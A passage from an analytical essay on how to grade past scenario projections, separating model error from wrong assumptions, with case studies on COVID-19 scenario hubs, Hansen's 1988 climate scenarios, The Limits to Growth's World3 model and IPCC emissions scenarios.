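Grading only the closer scenario gave biased estimates of model error for both vaccination levels, and the bias was larger in places whose true rate was further from the assumed one. Some bad projections looked nearly perfect because the errors cancelled, and some nearly perfect ones looked bad. The other two methods estimated the average error more accurately, and about equally well. Modelling the errors reproduced their full distribution in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcomes did so in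 10. Each comparison paired one model with one vaccination level. "Reproduced" here means only that a statistical test found no significant difference from the true distribution.

These results are modest, given that the test conditions were favourable. The simulated modellers reran their models honestly, all the data were perfect, and the models had roughly the right structure. The researchers also tried giving the grader the true speed of spread in each place, which a real grader would not have. When the grader lacked this information, estimating the missing outcomes made the errors look more varied than they were.

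Howerton and Lessler still prefer to estimate the missing outcomes in most cases. Researchers already have well-tested methods for this, and a mistake in the estimate shifts every model's error by the same amount, so the differences between models stay the same. Howerton and Lessler recommend using both of the more accurate methods where possible and comparing the results.

### Past climate models

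In 2020 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues graded 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. Climate models take "forcing" as an input. This is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Future forcing depends largely on emissions, which climate modellers can't be expected to predict, so the researchers compared each projection with observations twice, once on warming over time and once on warming per unit of forcing.

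Suppose a model projects 0.6°C of warming from 1.2 watts of added forcing, and the world warms by 0.4°C after only 0.8 watts. The projection is 50% too high, but the model and the world both warmed by 0.5°C per watt, so the error comes entirely from the assumed forcing. Hausfather and colleagues multiplied the warming per watt by 3.7 watts, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, to express it as a temperature.

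Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observations on warming over time, meaning that the 95% uncertainty range for the difference between projection and observations included zero. Fourteen were consistent on warming per unit of forcing. Five projections became consistent only after this adjustment for forcing, and one was no longer consistent after it.

Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, with a prediction of no change as the baseline. However, the average score was 0.69 both with and without the adjustment for forcing. The adjustment raised some projections' scores but lowered others by exposing errors that had cancelled each other out.

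The clearest case is a 1970 projection by J. Murray Mitchell. Its skill score was 0.91 on warming over time but only 0.41 on warming per unit of forcing. Mitchell's model, like several others of that decade, included only the influence of carbon dioxide, so its forcing was too low. Mitchell also assumed that the air warms at once, ignoring the delay caused by the oceans, and this made the model too sensitive. The two mistakes nearly cancelled, so a grader looking only at temperatures would have ranked the projection among the best of the period.

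### Hansen's 1988 scenarios

James Hansen and his colleagues at NASA published three scenarios in 1988, all run on the same climate model. Scenario A had very high emissions, Scenario C had drastic cuts, and Hansen's team called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three". Hausfather and colleagues graded them on the years up to 2017:

| Scenario | Growth in forcing | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming per unit of forcing |
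|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% too fast | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% too fast | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly flat after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overestimated the warming by about 54%. If observed warming is set at 100, B projected 154. If warming is proportional to forcing, the real world would have warmed by 127 under B's forcing. The miss then divides evenly:

154 − 100 = (154 − 127) + (127 − 100)

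54 = 27 + 27

On this rough calculation, wrong assumptions explain only half of the miss. B still counts as consistent with observations after the adjustment because the remaining gap is within the uncertainty, but this does not show that the model was right.

Gavin Schmidt reached a more favourable result in a 2018 post on RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists. He put B's excess forcing at 20–30% and traced most of it to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer. Hansen's team designed the scenarios in 1983, before governments signed the Montreal Protocol to restrict those gases. Schmidt estimated that with the right forcing, B's warming since 1984 would have been 0.20–0.22°C per decade instead of 0.28°C, close to the observed 0.19–0.21°C. But he took 20–30% off the trend, whereas correcting for a 20–30% excess means dividing by 1.2 to 1.3, which gives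 0.22–0.23°C, still close but slightly too warm. He also notes that a somewhat less sensitive model would probably have fitted better. Schmidt worked on the Hausfather study too, so the two assessments are not independent.

The size of the error also depends on the period. In January 2026, RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons* put observed warming since 1984 at 0.23°C per decade, against 0.29°C for Scenario B. By that measure, Scenario B's warming rate was about 26% too high.

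The adjustment works best when a scenario's assumptions were only moderately wrong, and it works poorly for Scenario C. All three scenarios used the same model, so they should get similar grades once the adjustment removes differences in forcing, but C does far worse than A and B. Because oceans respond slowly, temperatures keep rising for years after forcing levels off, which makes the ratio of warming to forcing misleadingly high.

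The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) objected to the statistics. Forcing accumulates from year to year, while temperature fluctuated around a trend in his tests, and an ordinary regression of one on the other can give falsely precise results. When he compared yearly changes instead, the models still didn't differ significantly from observations. But the uncertainty range for the observations ran from negative values to implausibly high ones, and he concluded that the records were too short to test the models at all. This conclusion seems too strong. A warming projection is mainly about slow responses, and McKitrick acknowledges that comparing yearly changes discards much of the information about them. Still, his objection shows that the division between model error and assumption error is itself an estimate that depends on the grader's statistical choices.

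He also pointed out that chance can affect how far a scenario appears to miss. Mount Pinatubo, a volcano in the Philippines, erupted in 1991 and cooled the early part of the 1988–2017 period, which made the later warming look steeper. After he removed the effects of volcanoes and El Niño, the observed warming trend for the period fell from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade, and Scenario B looked worse.

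### The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several research teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under shared assumptions. It released 14 rounds of projections between February 2021 and November 2022, with four scenarios in each. Most rounds combined high and low values of two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of a new variant.

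Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, graded the assumptions separately from the projections. They could check the assumptions about 19 of the 28 factors against later data, and the true value fell between the high and low assumptions for 14 of those. They had no good data on some of the others, such as how far people complied with restrictions. New variants were the main problem. In half of the rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not allowed for became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection.

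To grade the models, the researchers discarded the weeks after such a variant took over and kept only the scenarios closest to what happened, which left 31% of the original combinations of scenario and week. The range that was supposed to contain the outcome 95% of the time did so about 79% of the time for the teams' combined projection, and only about 40% of the time for a typical individual model. The combined projection had an error score 39–58% lower than that of a simple baseline in which current levels continued. It did worse than forecasts made only four weeks ahead, although those forecasters usually had more recent data.

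If wrong assumptions had caused most of the misses, the projections that the researchers kept because their assumptions were close to reality should have scored better than the rest, but they did so in only 24 of 42 comparisons. Howerton and colleagues take the other 18 as a sign that the projections were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. Good assumptions did not guarantee good projections either. In one round from 2021, the scenarios correctly bracketed both vaccine uptake and the transmissibility of the Delta variant, but the teams misjudged the timing and size of the Delta wave.

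This evaluation graded only the closest scenarios, a method that Howerton and Lessler later found to be biased. The 2023 researchers recognised part of the problem, warning that choosing the best scenarios afterwards could "tip the scales" against ordinary forecasters, who get only one attempt. They suggested rerunning the models with the true inputs instead.

### When "the assumptions failed" becomes an excuse

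An author can use this distinction to explain away almost any miss, as psychologists have found that expert forecasters often do. This is easiest when nobody has settled what counts as an assumption. Howerton and colleagues suggest that the Delta projections failed partly because vaccine protection faded unexpectedly fast. The models may have been sound if the rate of fading was an assumption of the scenario, but if the modellers were supposed to estimate it, they got it wrong.

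Howerton and Lessler discuss this ambiguity for any value fixed across all scenarios, such as vaccine effectiveness. A grader can treat such a value as a scenario assumption with only one setting or as part of the model. They recommend writing the evaluation plan when the scenarios are designed, so that nobody can make this choice later to improve a grade. They also advise choosing assumptions that people can measure afterwards, preferably on a continuous scale. A plan for the flu projection could name the source for vaccination figures, define how close to 50% is close enough, and specify whether the vaccine's effectiveness belongs to the scenario or to the model.

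A plan of this kind limits how much a forecaster can blame on wrong assumptions, but which error matters depends on the reader's purpose. Model error is the right measure for an official comparing two policies. Someone who built a sea wall based on Hansen's "most plausible" scenario also relied on its assumptions, so for that person the whole 54% counts as error.

### Stories about a single world

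Most famous scenarios describe the whole world once, so a grader does not have many places to compare, which largely rules out the two more accurate methods. The grader can still grade only the scenarios that came close, but that is the biased method, and a single scenario may not have come close at all.

A grader can still rerun the author's reasoning with the true inputs if the author explained it clearly enough. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes an example from 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI would match human abilities by comparing the computing power this might require with the growth in available computing power. Her central estimate fell in the 2050s, which by 2026 looked much too late. Her figures for spending and for the price of computing were close to what happened, but she assumed better algorithms would make training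 about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Overall, she expected effective computing power to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model gave a median date of 2043. When John Crox reran it with updated figures from Epoch AI, the date moved to 2030. This suggests that one badly wrong input caused most of the miss, rather than the structure of the argument. It is weaker evidence than the climate comparison, because Astral Codex Ten could check the new date only against other people's current forecasts, not against an outcome. The error still counts against Cotra's original estimate, because she was offering a forecast and the rate of algorithmic progress was one of the things she set out to estimate, though she said she had spent the least time on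 it.

When a story contains no model to rerun, the grader has to estimate the missing outcome by judgment, and an honest estimate will be a range. In the flu example, suppose the grader estimates that there would have been between 70 and 90 admissions if half the town had taken the vaccine. The model error is then between 10 and 30, and the assumption error is between −25 and −5. Even without exact figures, the grader can conclude that the model was too pessimistic and that the visible miss of 5 understates the model's error.

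Authors can make it easier to tell wrong assumptions from wrong reasoning by stating how their conclusions would change with different inputs. Howerton and Lessler suggest that modellers prepare in advance a simplified version of their model that gives the projection for any value of the assumptions. The author of a story could do the same with a few sentences, such as "if investment grows half as fast, this would happen three years later". A grader could then check the reasoning without asking the author to reconstruct it after the outcome is known.

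## Comparing model curves with data: The Limits to Growth

Unlike most global scenarios, those in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) come from a model that anyone can rerun. The Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials, commissioned the work from a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The team's model, World3, produces curves for population, food, industry and other quantities from 1900 to 2100, and graders have since compared them with up to fifty years of data. Most reported a good match with a scenario that ends in collapse. Some of the curves do match, but this is weak evidence that the collapse will follow.

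### How World3 works

World3 has five subsystems: population, food production, industrial production, pollution and non-renewable resources. It treats the world as a single unit, without distinguishing between countries or between rich and poor. Feedback loops connect the subsystems. Some drive growth, as when factories produce the goods needed to build more factories, and others restrain it. *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) gives figures for one of the restraining loops. Extracting resources takes 5% of industrial capital until nearly half of the original stock is gone. The share then climbs steeply, reaching 60% when a quarter of the stock remains, which leaves little capital for farms, schools or new factories.

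Delays can turn a slowdown into a collapse. Pollution may take decades to shorten lives or reduce harvests, so the economy can grow well past a sustainable level before anyone feels the damage. Population and industry then fall steeply, a pattern the team called "overshoot and collapse".

The book contained twelve scenarios, and later graders have concentrated on three. The "standard run" assumes that the physical, economic and social relationships of 1900–1970 continue unchanged, and it ends in collapse around the middle of the 21st century as resources run down and pollution rises. "Comprehensive technology" assumes practically unlimited resources, 75% recycling, pollution per unit of production cut to a quarter of its 1970 level, doubled crop yields and worldwide access to birth control. It also ends in collapse, but later in the century. "Stabilized world" adds social changes, including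 two-child families and a deliberate limit on industrial growth, and avoids collapse.

### What the authors predicted

Meadows and her colleagues wrote that they cared only about "broad behavior modes" and that their graphs were predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word". A behaviour mode is a general pattern, such as steady growth, levelling off, or overshoot and collapse. By that standard, a peak that comes ten years late matters much less than a curve with the wrong shape.

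The disclaimer doesn't cover the book's first conclusion, however, which was that if the growth trends of the time continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and "the most probable result" would be a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. This is a conditional forecast with a deadline of 2072 and a rough ranking of the outcomes, and nobody can grade it yet.

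Many critics have instead graded the book on a prediction it never made, that the world would run out of resources and collapse by 2000. Turner found this prediction attributed to the book in textbooks, newspapers and a 2002 United Nations Environment Programme report. In every scenario in the book, the world economy is still growing in 2000. An early and influential *New York Times* review also attributed to the book a statement that reserves of silver, tungsten and mercury would be gone within 40 years, but the book had credited that figure to the US Bureau of Mines.

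### Turner's comparison for 1970 to 2000

Turner, who worked at Australia's national research agency CSIRO, collected data on the eight quantities plotted in the book. He started in 1970 because the modellers had used earlier data to set up World3, and he scaled most series to equal the model's value in that year. He then used three measures of error:

Value difference = (scenario − observed) ÷ observed, in the final year

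Rate difference = (scenario's recent change − observed change) ÷ observed change

Normalized deviation = √(average of (scenario − observed)²) ÷ average observed value

Suppose a quantity was 100, 110 and 120 at three successive dates, and a scenario had 100, 115 and 130. The scenario's final value is 8% too high, and the normalized deviation is √((0 + 25 + 100) ÷ 3) ÷ 110, or about 6%. But the scenario rose by 15 in the last step and the real quantity rose by 10, so the rate difference is 50% even though the values are close.

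Turner treated value differences up to 20% and rate differences up to 50% as within the normal uncertainty of the data and the model. His results for 2000, in per cent, were:

| Quantity | Standard run, value | Standard run, rate | Comprehensive technology, value | Stabilized world, value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | +25 | 0 | −25 |
| Birth rate | +15 | −15 | +5 | −30 |
| Death rate | +40 | +70 | −10 | 0 |
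| Resources remaining | −25 to −5 | +80 to +415 | 0 to +30 | −10 to +20 |
| Services per person | −5 to +30 | +25 to +470 | +35 to +80 | +45 to +90 |
| Food per person | −5 | −30 | +100 | +25 |
| Industrial output per person | +5 | +10 | +35 | +10 |
| Pollution | +15 | +80 | −55 | −55 |

The standard run fits best overall. Its normalized deviation was below 20% for everything except the death rate, and its figures for food and industrial output are impressive for a 30-year projection. But Turner's table doesn't support his claim that the comparison is "well within uncertainty bounds of nearly all the data" for both size and trend. Only four of the eight quantities (population, birth rate, food and industrial output) clearly meet both tolerances. Food would also have failed if he had allowed rate differences of only 25%, while pollution would have passed if he had allowed 100%.

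The standard run got a perfect score for population even though it had too many births and too many deaths. At roughly 22 births and 9 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a 15% overestimate of births adds 3.3 births and a 40% overestimate of deaths adds 3.6 deaths, so the two errors nearly cancel.

The standard run's most damaging error is in resources, because their depletion is a main cause of its collapse. Turner assumed that metals would never run short and based his estimates on fuels alone, using a high and a low figure for the original stock. Even compared with the estimate based on the low figure, the standard run had too few resources left in 2000 and was using them up 80% too fast.

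World3's "persistent pollution" has no observable unit, so Turner also had to choose a proxy for it. He used the amount of carbon dioxide in the air above 300 parts per million, the level in about 1900. On this measure, pollution grew 2.7-fold between 1970 and 2000, compared with slightly more than threefold in the standard run. Subtracting 300 is defensible because the model sets pollution to zero in 1900. But if he had subtracted the pre-industrial level of about 280, the observed growth would have been about twofold, and the standard run's error would have risen from 15% to more than 50%.

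In 2014 Turner published an update, *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, which again found that the data matched the standard run. The University of Melbourne's web summary, which has the same title, presented this as showing that the book's forecasts were accurate after 40 years. The update also drew attention to the dates in the standard run, in which industrial output per person begins a sharp decline in about 2015, death rates rise from 2020, and population falls after about 2030. The economist John Quiggin, in *Is global collapse imminent?* (2015), called the 2015 decline "a pretty big call", since 2015 was less than four months away when he first published the post in 2014.

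It was wrong, at least about the date. In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) found slower growth in industrial production in recent years but no turning point yet. They also noted that the world death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. Covid-19 caused that rise, and World3 does not include pandemics, so only a generous grader would count it as a hit.

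### Herrington's follow-up

*Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst 2020), a master's thesis at Harvard, repeated the exercise with data available in 2019. Gaya Branderhorst later published the work under the name Gaya Herrington. Turner directed the thesis, so it is not a fully independent check. The thesis used the version of World3 from the 2004 edition of the book, which added measures of human welfare and ecological footprint, for a total of ten variables. It also added a fourth scenario, "business as usual 2", which doubles the resources in the standard run and ends in collapse from pollution rather than resource depletion.

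For each variable, Branderhorst identified the scenario closest to the data, provided that it met the tolerances, and credited every scenario that tied. She also repeated the comparison with the 1972 version of the model, using only the three scenarios that Turner had used:

| Comparison | Standard run | Doubled resources | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
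| 1972 model, Turner in 2014 | 6 | – | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 1972 model, Branderhorst | 3 | – | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2004 model, Branderhorst | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The journal article *Update to limits to growth* (2021) reports the same general result. The standard run was no longer among the two scenarios that fitted the data most closely, and the stabilized world scenario fitted worst.

These counts are less reliable than they look because Branderhorst did not apply her rule strictly. It required a scenario to meet the tolerances for both value and rate, but none did for industrial output. She credited the two nearest scenarios, with rate differences of 62% and 64%, and explained that she was balancing the importance of the rate against its sensitivity. Every scenario also missed the rate tolerance for the death rate, food and ecological footprint, so the rule should have made at least those three variables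 inconclusive, rather than two. Applying the rule strictly to the figures in the thesis gives counts of about 3, 4, 5 and 2, with four variables inconclusive. The order stays the same, but the leading scenario is then only two variables ahead of the standard run.

The choice of data mattered here too. Branderhorst used two measures of pollution, and a scenario needed to match only one. Pollution in all four scenarios was about 60% too high compared with carbon dioxide, the measure Turner had used, but only about 20% too low compared with discarded plastic.

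In a plain-language summary of the work, the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021), Herrington called World3 the most accurate long-range forecasting model she knew. But the modellers had revised the 2004 version after seeing part of the period on which she graded it. The 1972 version is a better test of foresight, and it did worse. Its standard run was only 7% too low on population and 9% too low on food, but its remaining resources were 27–45% lower than the various estimates implied.

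### What the data can tell apart

The thesis's most important finding is that the 2004 model's scenarios had hardly separated by the time the data ended. The four curves were nearly identical for resources and pollution, and for several other variables they diverge significantly only after 2020. Branderhorst warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

In other words, the data had little discriminating power, which is the ability of the evidence so far to distinguish one scenario from another. This depends on how far apart the scenarios are compared with the uncertainty in the data. Suppose measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. If one scenario gives 100, another gives 102 and the measurement is 102, the result is only 1.02 times as likely under the second scenario as under the first. If the scenarios give 100 and 130 and the measurement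 is 130, the result is 90 times as likely under the second. The second scenario has an error of zero in both cases, so its error alone doesn't show how strongly the data favor it.

Turner's comparison distinguished the scenarios better, since comprehensive technology had twice as much food per person as the world had in 2000. But that scenario and stabilized world both assumed sweeping changes that nobody made. Their failure is mainly evidence that the world didn't adopt those policies, and tells us little about what happens to a world that carries on without them. To test that, a grader would need a rival scenario in which business as usual leads to slower growth without a collapse, and neither Turner nor Branderhorst included one. A grader who asks which of the book's scenarios fits best also accepts the book's set of possible futures, and *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy*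 (2026) argues that the choice of that set also involved value judgments.

Thirty years of data could show that World3 described growth fairly well but leave its account of collapse almost untested, because the parts of the model that cause collapse had barely begun to operate. Turner estimated that 76–91% of the original energy resources remained in 2000, and extraction becomes much more expensive only when about half are gone. Pollution had roughly tripled since 1970, but the model assumes that it must reach 40 times the 1970 level to cut life expectancy by 10%. At the 2000 level, the cut was about 0.2%.

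Turner thought the fit supported the whole model, because its parts are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one should produce errors elsewhere. He called the result "considerable but not complete confirmation" of overshoot and collapse. The argument is somewhat convincing for the links that were active, such as those between industry, food and population. But the population curve fit the data despite errors in births and deaths, and a flaw in a link that is still inactive can't produce errors anywhere.

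### Population against a simple extrapolation

A smooth curve is also easy to match. According to current United Nations estimates, world population was about 3.34 billion in 1965 and 3.70 billion in 1970. Someone in 1970 with a ruler could have extended that increase of 72 million a year:

Straight line for 2000: 3.70 + 30 × 0.072 = 5.86 billion

Someone who instead expected the same percentage growth, about 2.07% a year, would have calculated:

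Constant growth for 2000: 3.70 × 1.0207³⁰ = 6.84 billion

The actual figures were about 6.15 billion in 2000 and 7.8 billion in 2020. The errors of these two methods and of the 1972 scenarios are:

| Projection from 1970 | Error in 2000 | Error in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −5% | −6% |
| Constant percentage growth | +11% | +32% |
| Standard run | 0% | −7% |
| Comprehensive technology | 0% | −1% |
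| Stabilized world | −25% | −36% |

World3 deserves some credit because its standard run matched population far better than constant percentage growth, which was a natural assumption in 1970. But after 50 years the standard run had no clear advantage over the straight line, and the comprehensive technology scenario did best, even though the world did not meet its assumptions. The population record therefore gives no reason to prefer the standard run. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) fits world population from 1970 to 2023 with a growth curve that has only two adjustable numbers, but comparing that curve with a 1972 model would be unfair because the researchers who fitted it knew the outcome.

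### Refitting the model

Nebel and colleagues asked instead how World3 would have to change to match the data better. They selected 35 of its parameters and had a computer vary them one at a time, keeping any value that reduced the total error across eight data series. The computer repeated this until the error stopped falling. The total error was a weighted average of the normalized deviations, with the most weight on population because its data are the most reliable.

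The error fell by 18%, from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272. The fit improved for population, industry, pollution, services and ecological footprint, but got worse for food, resources and human welfare. Some of the new parameter values are hard to believe. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose to 102%. An impossible value that improves the fit is probably compensating for a mistake elsewhere in the model.

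The refitted model still collapses, between 2024 and 2030, because of resource depletion. But Nebel and colleagues caution that the timing of the peaks is unreliable. They also caution that the model's relationships are valid only for the "rising edge", the period of growth, because a real collapse would rearrange the economy.

Refitting can improve a model, but it can't be used to grade the original, because the researchers chose the new values to match outcomes they already knew. The lower error also doesn't show that the new version predicts better. To test that, they could have fitted the model to data up to 2000 and then scored it on the next two decades. The refitted model does give a new prediction, which graders can check after 2030.

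The study also compared the existing scenarios, which provides a useful check on the earlier rankings. The standard run was slightly closer to the data than the version with doubled resources (0.332 against 0.347), the reverse of Branderhorst's order. Both studies used the same edition of World3, but Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates instead of levels for five of the eight series, measured pollution by carbon dioxide alone and weighted the variables differently. If reasonable choices like these can change which scenario fits better, the data don't yet favour either one.

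A more recent but less systematic comparison is Warm (2026), *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, a guest post on a blog about collapse that looked for signs of the limits in current data. According to *Limits to Growth Update*, a sympathetic commentary, Warm used motor vehicle production to represent industrial output and found that growth was slowing. Vehicle production is easy to count, but it can flatten because people keep cars longer or because buyers in rich countries already have enough of them, and neither would be a sign that industry as a whole was about to shrink.

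### Criticisms of the model and a famous bet

The economist William Nordhaus criticized World3 in 1973 for lacking an empirical basis, writing that "not a single relationship or variable" came from real data. Branderhorst, who is sympathetic to the model, says this was wrong because the team had used historical data to set its numerical values. She also repeats a reply from Jay Forrester, whose work World3 was based on, and his colleagues, who said Nordhaus had examined equations in isolation and ignored the feedback between them. The first reply refutes Nordhaus's literal claim but only part of his criticism, because choosing a plausible number for a relationship does not test whether the relationship exists. Later data have hardly tested the link between scarcity and extraction costs, for example.

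In the 1973 book *Models of Doom*, H. S. D. Cole and colleagues argued that World3 gave too little credit to technology, and judged it inadequate by the standards of linear modelling. Branderhorst answers that those were the wrong standards for a model built around feedback, and that several scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* assumed very rapid technical progress and still declined. That is a fair reply to the charge that the team ignored technology, but it doesn't settle whether the costs and side effects that undo the progress in those scenarios, which are also assumptions, are realistic. The critics were at least partly right about resources. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, later acknowledged that fossil fuels had turned out to be more plentiful than the standard run assumed.

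Other critics showed that small changes to some parameters could greatly alter World3's curves. Turner reran the model with their changes and found that it still overshot and collapsed. Supporters often argue more broadly that most runs end in collapse under widely varying assumptions, and *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports the same. This shows that collapse is a stable feature of World3's equations, but it cannot show that the equations are right, because every run uses them.

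A bet between the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon did not test *The Limits to Growth*, though many people think it settled the matter. In 1980 Ehrlich bet that growing scarcity would raise the price of five metals by 1990. The price fell and he lost. He would have won over some other ten-year periods, but that would not have tested the book either. Ehrlich was not one of its authors, and World3 has no prices for individual metals. Some of World3's scenarios collapse even with unlimited resources. All of them have the world economy growing throughout the 1980s, so metal prices in that decade could not have distinguished the scenarios that collapse from those that don't.

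## Testing a range of futures: IPCC emissions scenarios

Climate modellers need figures for future emissions to project future temperatures, and since 1990 they have taken them from sets of scenarios instead of a single forecast. Graders can now compare the oldest sets with about thirty years of data. They usually test coverage, meaning whether the outcome fell inside the set's range. In December 2020, two groups published evaluations. One found no systematic error in the scenarios' emissions, and the other found that recent scenarios had projected emissions that were too high. These findings are compatible because the groups tested different things.

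Four sets have supplied the IPCC's assessments:

| Set | Published | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| SA90 | 1990 | Four scenarios, two of them with climate policies |
| IS92 | 1992 | Six scenarios, none with new climate policies |
| SRES | 2000 | Forty scenarios in four families, none with new climate policies |
| RCP and SSP | 2011 and 2017 | Four pathways for greenhouse gases (RCPs) and five social and economic storylines (SSPs), which modellers combine |

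The number in an RCP's name is its forcing in 2100, so RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre. Climate researchers call scenarios without new climate policies "baselines", but graders use that word for simple rival predictions. Calling the former "no-policy scenarios" avoids confusion.

### The refusal to give probabilities

The SRES scenarios came from six modelling teams, and the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* called them all "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". The IPCC explained that the writers chose four storylines partly because an even number has no middle one for readers to mistake for the most likely. The writers also published the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of emissions in the existing literature, but the IPCC warned against reading these as probabilities. Many modellers had used the earlier IS92a scenario as a reference case, so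 similar emissions were common in the literature whether or not they were likely. The IPCC also said that the writers had excluded outlying "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, which seems to require some judgment of likelihood.

The dispute began when the IPCC used these scenarios in 2001 to project between 1.4 and 5.8°C of warming by 2100. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, and nobody said how likely 5.8°C was. According to the IPCC's 2007 account, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected that users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume they were all equally likely. People on his side thought experts should supply the probabilities, because experts have techniques for controlling the known biases in such judgments and most decision-makers do not.

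Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), two of the SRES writers, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. Grubler and others later added that no method of assigning probabilities to a century of social and economic change was well enough accepted to pass the IPCC's review. In *Agreeing to disagree*, Swart, Bernstein and colleagues (2009) trace part of the quarrel to a difference between disciplines. Natural scientists mostly study systems whose past determines their future, while social scientists study people, who can choose a goal and change course to reach it. Emissions depend on such choices, including those made by the governments that read the scenarios.

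In 2004, Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme took a third position. They argued that any exact emissions path has almost no chance of happening, since there are infinitely many, but that people can still judge one group of similar paths to be more likely than another.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, gave the fullest defence of refusing to assign probabilities. They argued that people tend to believe whichever expert probabilities suit their existing values, and that wrong probabilities can lead planners to prepare for too narrow a set of futures. They proposed starting from the available policies and asking under what conditions each would fail. Suppose policy A is better than policy B for anyone who thinks a doubling of carbon dioxide is more likely to cause over 3.5°C of warming than under it. Readers then only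 need to judge whether warming is likely to exceed that threshold, without agreeing on a whole probability distribution.

Schneider was right about how people would use the scenarios. A 1994 review of IS92 found no objective basis for calling any of the six scenarios likely and advised modellers to use the full range. The IPCC noted that many studies nevertheless used only IS92a and called it "business as usual". In 2001 Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper estimated a 90% range for future warming by treating 35 SRES scenarios as equally likely, as Schneider had predicted. These cases show that readers will supply their own probabilities when a report gives none, though not that expert probabilities would have been accurate.

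### Two evaluations

*An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2021) compared all four sets with carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry since 1990. Emissions rose from 6.2 billion tonnes of carbon (GtC) in 1990 to 10 GtC in 2018, or about 1.7% a year. That was well inside the ranges of IS92, SRES and the no-policy SSPs, and slightly above the highest SA90 scenario. The researchers concluded that the scenarios had not systematically overestimated or underestimated global emissions.

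*IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth* (Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues, 2021) covers only recent no-policy scenarios, namely those in the database for the IPCC's fifth assessment and those based on the SSPs. It compares their growth rates with actual ones from 2005, when most of these scenarios start, to 2017. Actual emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of the first group and 73% of the second, mainly because income per person grew more slowly than the modellers assumed.

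Both groups had a stake in the question. Detlef van Vuuren and Rob Swart, who worked on the first evaluation, had helped produce IPCC scenarios. Justin Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr, who worked on the second, had already criticised the high-emission ones.

### The Kaya identity

Burgess and colleagues found the source of the error with the Kaya identity, which splits emissions into four factors:

Emissions = population × (income ÷ population) × (energy ÷ income) × (emissions ÷ energy)

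The equation is true by definition, because population, income and energy cancel out. It is useful because the growth rates of the four factors add up, almost exactly, to the growth rate of emissions. The first row below shows approximate figures for the world between 1990 and 2017, based mainly on data in Pedersen and colleagues. The other two rows are invented scenarios. All figures are per cent a year:

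| | Population | Income per person | Energy per unit of income | Carbon per unit of energy | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | +1.3 | +1.5 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.7 |
| Scenario X | +1.3 | +2.3 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +2.5 |
| Scenario Y | +1.3 | +2.3 | −1.9 | 0.0 | +1.7 |

Scenario X overestimates income growth by 0.8 points and gets everything else right, so after 27 years its emissions are about 24% too high. Scenario Y makes the same income error but also overestimates how fast energy efficiency improves. The two errors cancel, so its emissions are exactly right, and a grader who looks only at emissions would give it full marks.

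The recent no-policy scenarios mostly resembled X. Globally, their population figures were accurate and their energy per unit of income matched the data, so the error in income led to an error in emissions. In Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, they were more like Y, with too much income growth and too little energy per unit of income. These errors are related because income is the denominator of that ratio.

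This also limits what the identity can show. It gives each factor's arithmetic contribution to the miss, but it doesn't establish that emissions would have matched the scenarios if income had grown as expected, because faster growth might have changed how much energy each unit of income required.

### Why the two grades differ

The two groups chose different scenarios and set different standards for a pass. Pedersen and colleagues asked whether emissions fell inside each range, while Burgess and colleagues asked whether they fell near the middle of the most recent ones. If emissions grew more slowly than in 83% of scenarios, they still grew faster than in the other 17%, so they were inside that range too and met Pedersen and colleagues' standard. The groups largely agree on the no-policy SSPs, where Pedersen and colleagues also found emissions near the low end of the range and economic growth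 below its range.

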